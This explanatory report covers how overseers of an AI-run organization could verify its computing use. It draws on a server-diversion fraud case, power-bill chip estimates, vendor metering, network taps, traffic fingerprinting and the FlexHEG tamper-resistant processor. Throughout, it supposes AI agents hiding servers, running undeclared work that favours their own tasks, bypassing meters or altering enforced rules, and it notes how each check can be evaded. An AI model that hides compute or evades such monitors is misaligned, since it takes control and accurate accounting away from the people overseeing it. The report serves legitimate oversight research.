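According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed it would use them itself. It allegedly had many of them repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent to China. To satisfy the manufacturer's compliance staff, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working copies, where the real ones should have been. Before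 a later inspection by the U.S. Commerce Department, a broker and an associate allegedly used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing so.

The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that the co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty and that the third man has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and has said that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

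An AI-run organization could use the same trick to hide computing, by leaving dummies at the declared site and running the real servers somewhere else. The number of machines at the site would still match the purchase records. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works, check the stickers for tampering and verify the identity of anyone who represents the company. They report that one of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

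Two of Avellar and Grunewald's other suggestions do not depend on stickers. An inspector can demand at short notice that the owner send back a few randomly chosen chips, which is difficult if the chips are in another country. A trusted server can also send a chip a message and time the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 200 kilometers from the server. An owner can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. They rate both methods as highly effective, though neither is in use yet for export controls.

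### From a power bill to a ceiling on chips

A checker who states their assumptions can use an electricity bill to estimate how many chips an organization might be running. Suppose an organization reports owning 1,200 H100s in one building, and the electricity company's bill for June shows 1,440,000 kilowatt-hours, an average of 2,000 kilowatts over the month's 720 hours.

The checker first has to subtract the electricity used for cooling and other building equipment. This amount varies between data centers, and Epoch AI assumes that a site draws 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power as its computing equipment. The checker then divides the remaining power by the power per chip. Epoch AI uses 1,275 watts for each H100 and its share of the server, and multiplies this by about 1.14 to include networking and other equipment, which gives 1,453 watts. These figures are for full load, and the average over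 a month would be lower.

| Step | Likely case | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Average power for the site | 2,000 kW | 2,000 kW |
| Site power ÷ computing power | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Power for computing equipment | 1,538 kW | 1,818 kW |
| Power per chip at full load | 1,453 W | 1,275 W |
| Assumed average load | 85% | 70% |
| Average power per chip | 1,235 W | 893 W |
| Number of chips | About 1,250 | About 2,040 |

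The load percentages and the ratio of 1.3 are assumptions for the example. In the likely case, the bill supports the report. But the organization could be running as many as 840 undeclared chips, twice the number behind the June gap. A separate meter on the computing equipment would remove the uncertainty about cooling. If it showed 1,538 kilowatts, the maximum would fall to about 1,720 chips, and 520 of them could still be undeclared.

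This ceiling fails if chips run at a lower average load than the checker assumed or if the site has its own generators. It also applies only to H100s. Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's newer GB200 imply about 826 watts for the same peak computing speed as one H100, so an organization that replaced its chips without reporting it could get about 1.8 times as much computing from the same electricity. Training can also use little power. Ansari cites about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model that researchers released in 2022. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, or 7.5 percent of the power in the example.

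A bill for one building also doesn't cover computing in a second one. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centers and accounting for known ones as separate problems. To find hidden ones, they rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies, supplemented by satellite images. An AI-run organization has few employees who could blow the whistle, and a firm's directors have no intelligence agency. However, AI agents can't carry servers or connect cables, so a hidden site still requires a landlord, a delivery company and technicians. The organization's payments to contractors may be the best evidence of a hidden site.

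### Proposals for an outside meter on owned machines

Purchase records and power bills put an upper limit on how much computing an organization could have done, but a meter that the organization doesn't control could record how much it actually did. One commercial service already does something like this, and researchers have proposed three designs that are more demanding.

#### Hardware that the vendor meters

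Some vendors install equipment at a customer's site and charge for it by use. Hewlett Packard Enterprise calls this service GreenLake, and Dell offers similar contracts. The customer usually commits to a minimum, and software reports any use above it to the vendor, which sends a monthly bill.

These contracts create the same opposed interests as a cloud rental. The service has been on the market for years, so an organization could adopt it now. But as with reserved cloud capacity, part of the bill is flat, and a server may count as used while its chips are idle. The directors would also have to trust software that runs near machines the agents control. A contract could help by requiring the vendor to operate the meter and tell the directors when readings stop. The meter would still miss any machine from another supplier.

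#### Sensors and network taps

Baker and colleagues propose devices that sit outside the chips, so that inspectors could add them to existing data centers. Analog sensors would measure physical signals such as power use. Separate, physically secured computers would rerun parts of the declared work and use the sensor readings for compute accounting. Network taps would copy the data that chips exchange, and inspectors would compare it with what the declared jobs should have produced.

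Power meters are ordinary products, and the laboratory tests described earlier show that a current sensor can detect some hidden jobs, but the complete system does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues list sensors, suitable taps, tamper-proof server enclosures and the secured computers among what engineers still have to develop or build. Engineers also need better models of how much power and time a given job should take, and ways to recognize code written to deceive the checker.

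The checker would have to trust whoever installs and guards the devices. If an agent could reroute a cable around a tap or power a server from an unmetered socket, the readings would be incomplete. Baker and colleagues designed the system for rival states and for thousands of chips used over several months. Directors with a few racks could start with much less, such as a power meter on each rack that sends its readings to an account the agents can't reach.

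#### Fingerprints of all traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that records everything entering or leaving a data center without showing the data to the checker. It relies on hashes, short fingerprints of data. Anyone with the original data can calculate the same hash, but it is practically impossible to produce different data that match it.

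1. Every connection between the data center and the outside world passes through the device.
2. The device removes places where the operator could hide a message, such as optional fields in the packets and small variations in their timing.
3. It calculates hashes of the contents and sends them to the checker.
4. The operator stores the original data.
5. The checker later chooses some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. A secured facility then repeats the declared computation to see whether it produces the same output.

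The checker can test a random sample of the records. If the operator has misreported 0.1 percent of all records, testing 3,200 gives the checker about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one misreported record.

The checker and the operator do not need to trust the same processor. Where the hashes leave the device, a passive optical splitter lets the operator see exactly what the checker receives and confirm that it contains no secrets. The two sides jointly generate the random numbers that replace some packet fields, using a digital version of a coin flip.

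The device is still a design, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a relatively small amount for parts. The design assumes someone physically monitors the building, because one unrecorded cable or radio link would defeat it. Repeating a computation exactly can also be difficult, because AI systems do not always produce the same output from the same input.

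A more serious limitation for an AI-run organization is that the device is meant to stop hidden results from leaving the data center, not to detect hidden work inside it. A rival state that secretly trained a model would probably want to move it elsewhere, but an agent might not need to. It could train a scheduler that favors its own tasks, as in the earlier example, and run it on the same machines, so no hidden result would leave the data center. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that taps on the internal network could add protection, and say they will cover these in later work.

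#### A tamper-resistant processor beside the chip

The most ambitious proposal places the meter next to the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes FlexHEG, a system in which each AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the "guarantee processor". All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through this processor, so it can track what the AI chip does and sign statements about it. For example, it can certify that a training run used less than a certain number of FLOP without revealing the exact total or the code. The processors on many chips can combine their records to describe a job that runs on all of them.

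If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys, so the processor can no longer sign anything. The owners can also set the circuit to disable the AI chip permanently. The guarantee processor's software would need regular updates, perhaps every three months, and could stop the AI chip from running until its operator installs them.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complex their rules can be. Ansari classifies on-chip metering, including FlexHEG, as "requires R&D" and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough chips have it. Ansari also warns that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much it would slow the AI chip.

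A checker would have to trust the processor's design, the factories that make it and whoever can change its software, instead of the organization's administrators. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source, with outside monitoring of the supply chain. In an AI-run organization, people would have to keep control of software updates, or an agent might be able to change the rules that the processor enforces. The signed statements would cover only chips with the device. An organization could report those chips accurately and run hidden work on older ones, so the checker would still need purchase records and power bills to look for chips outside the system.
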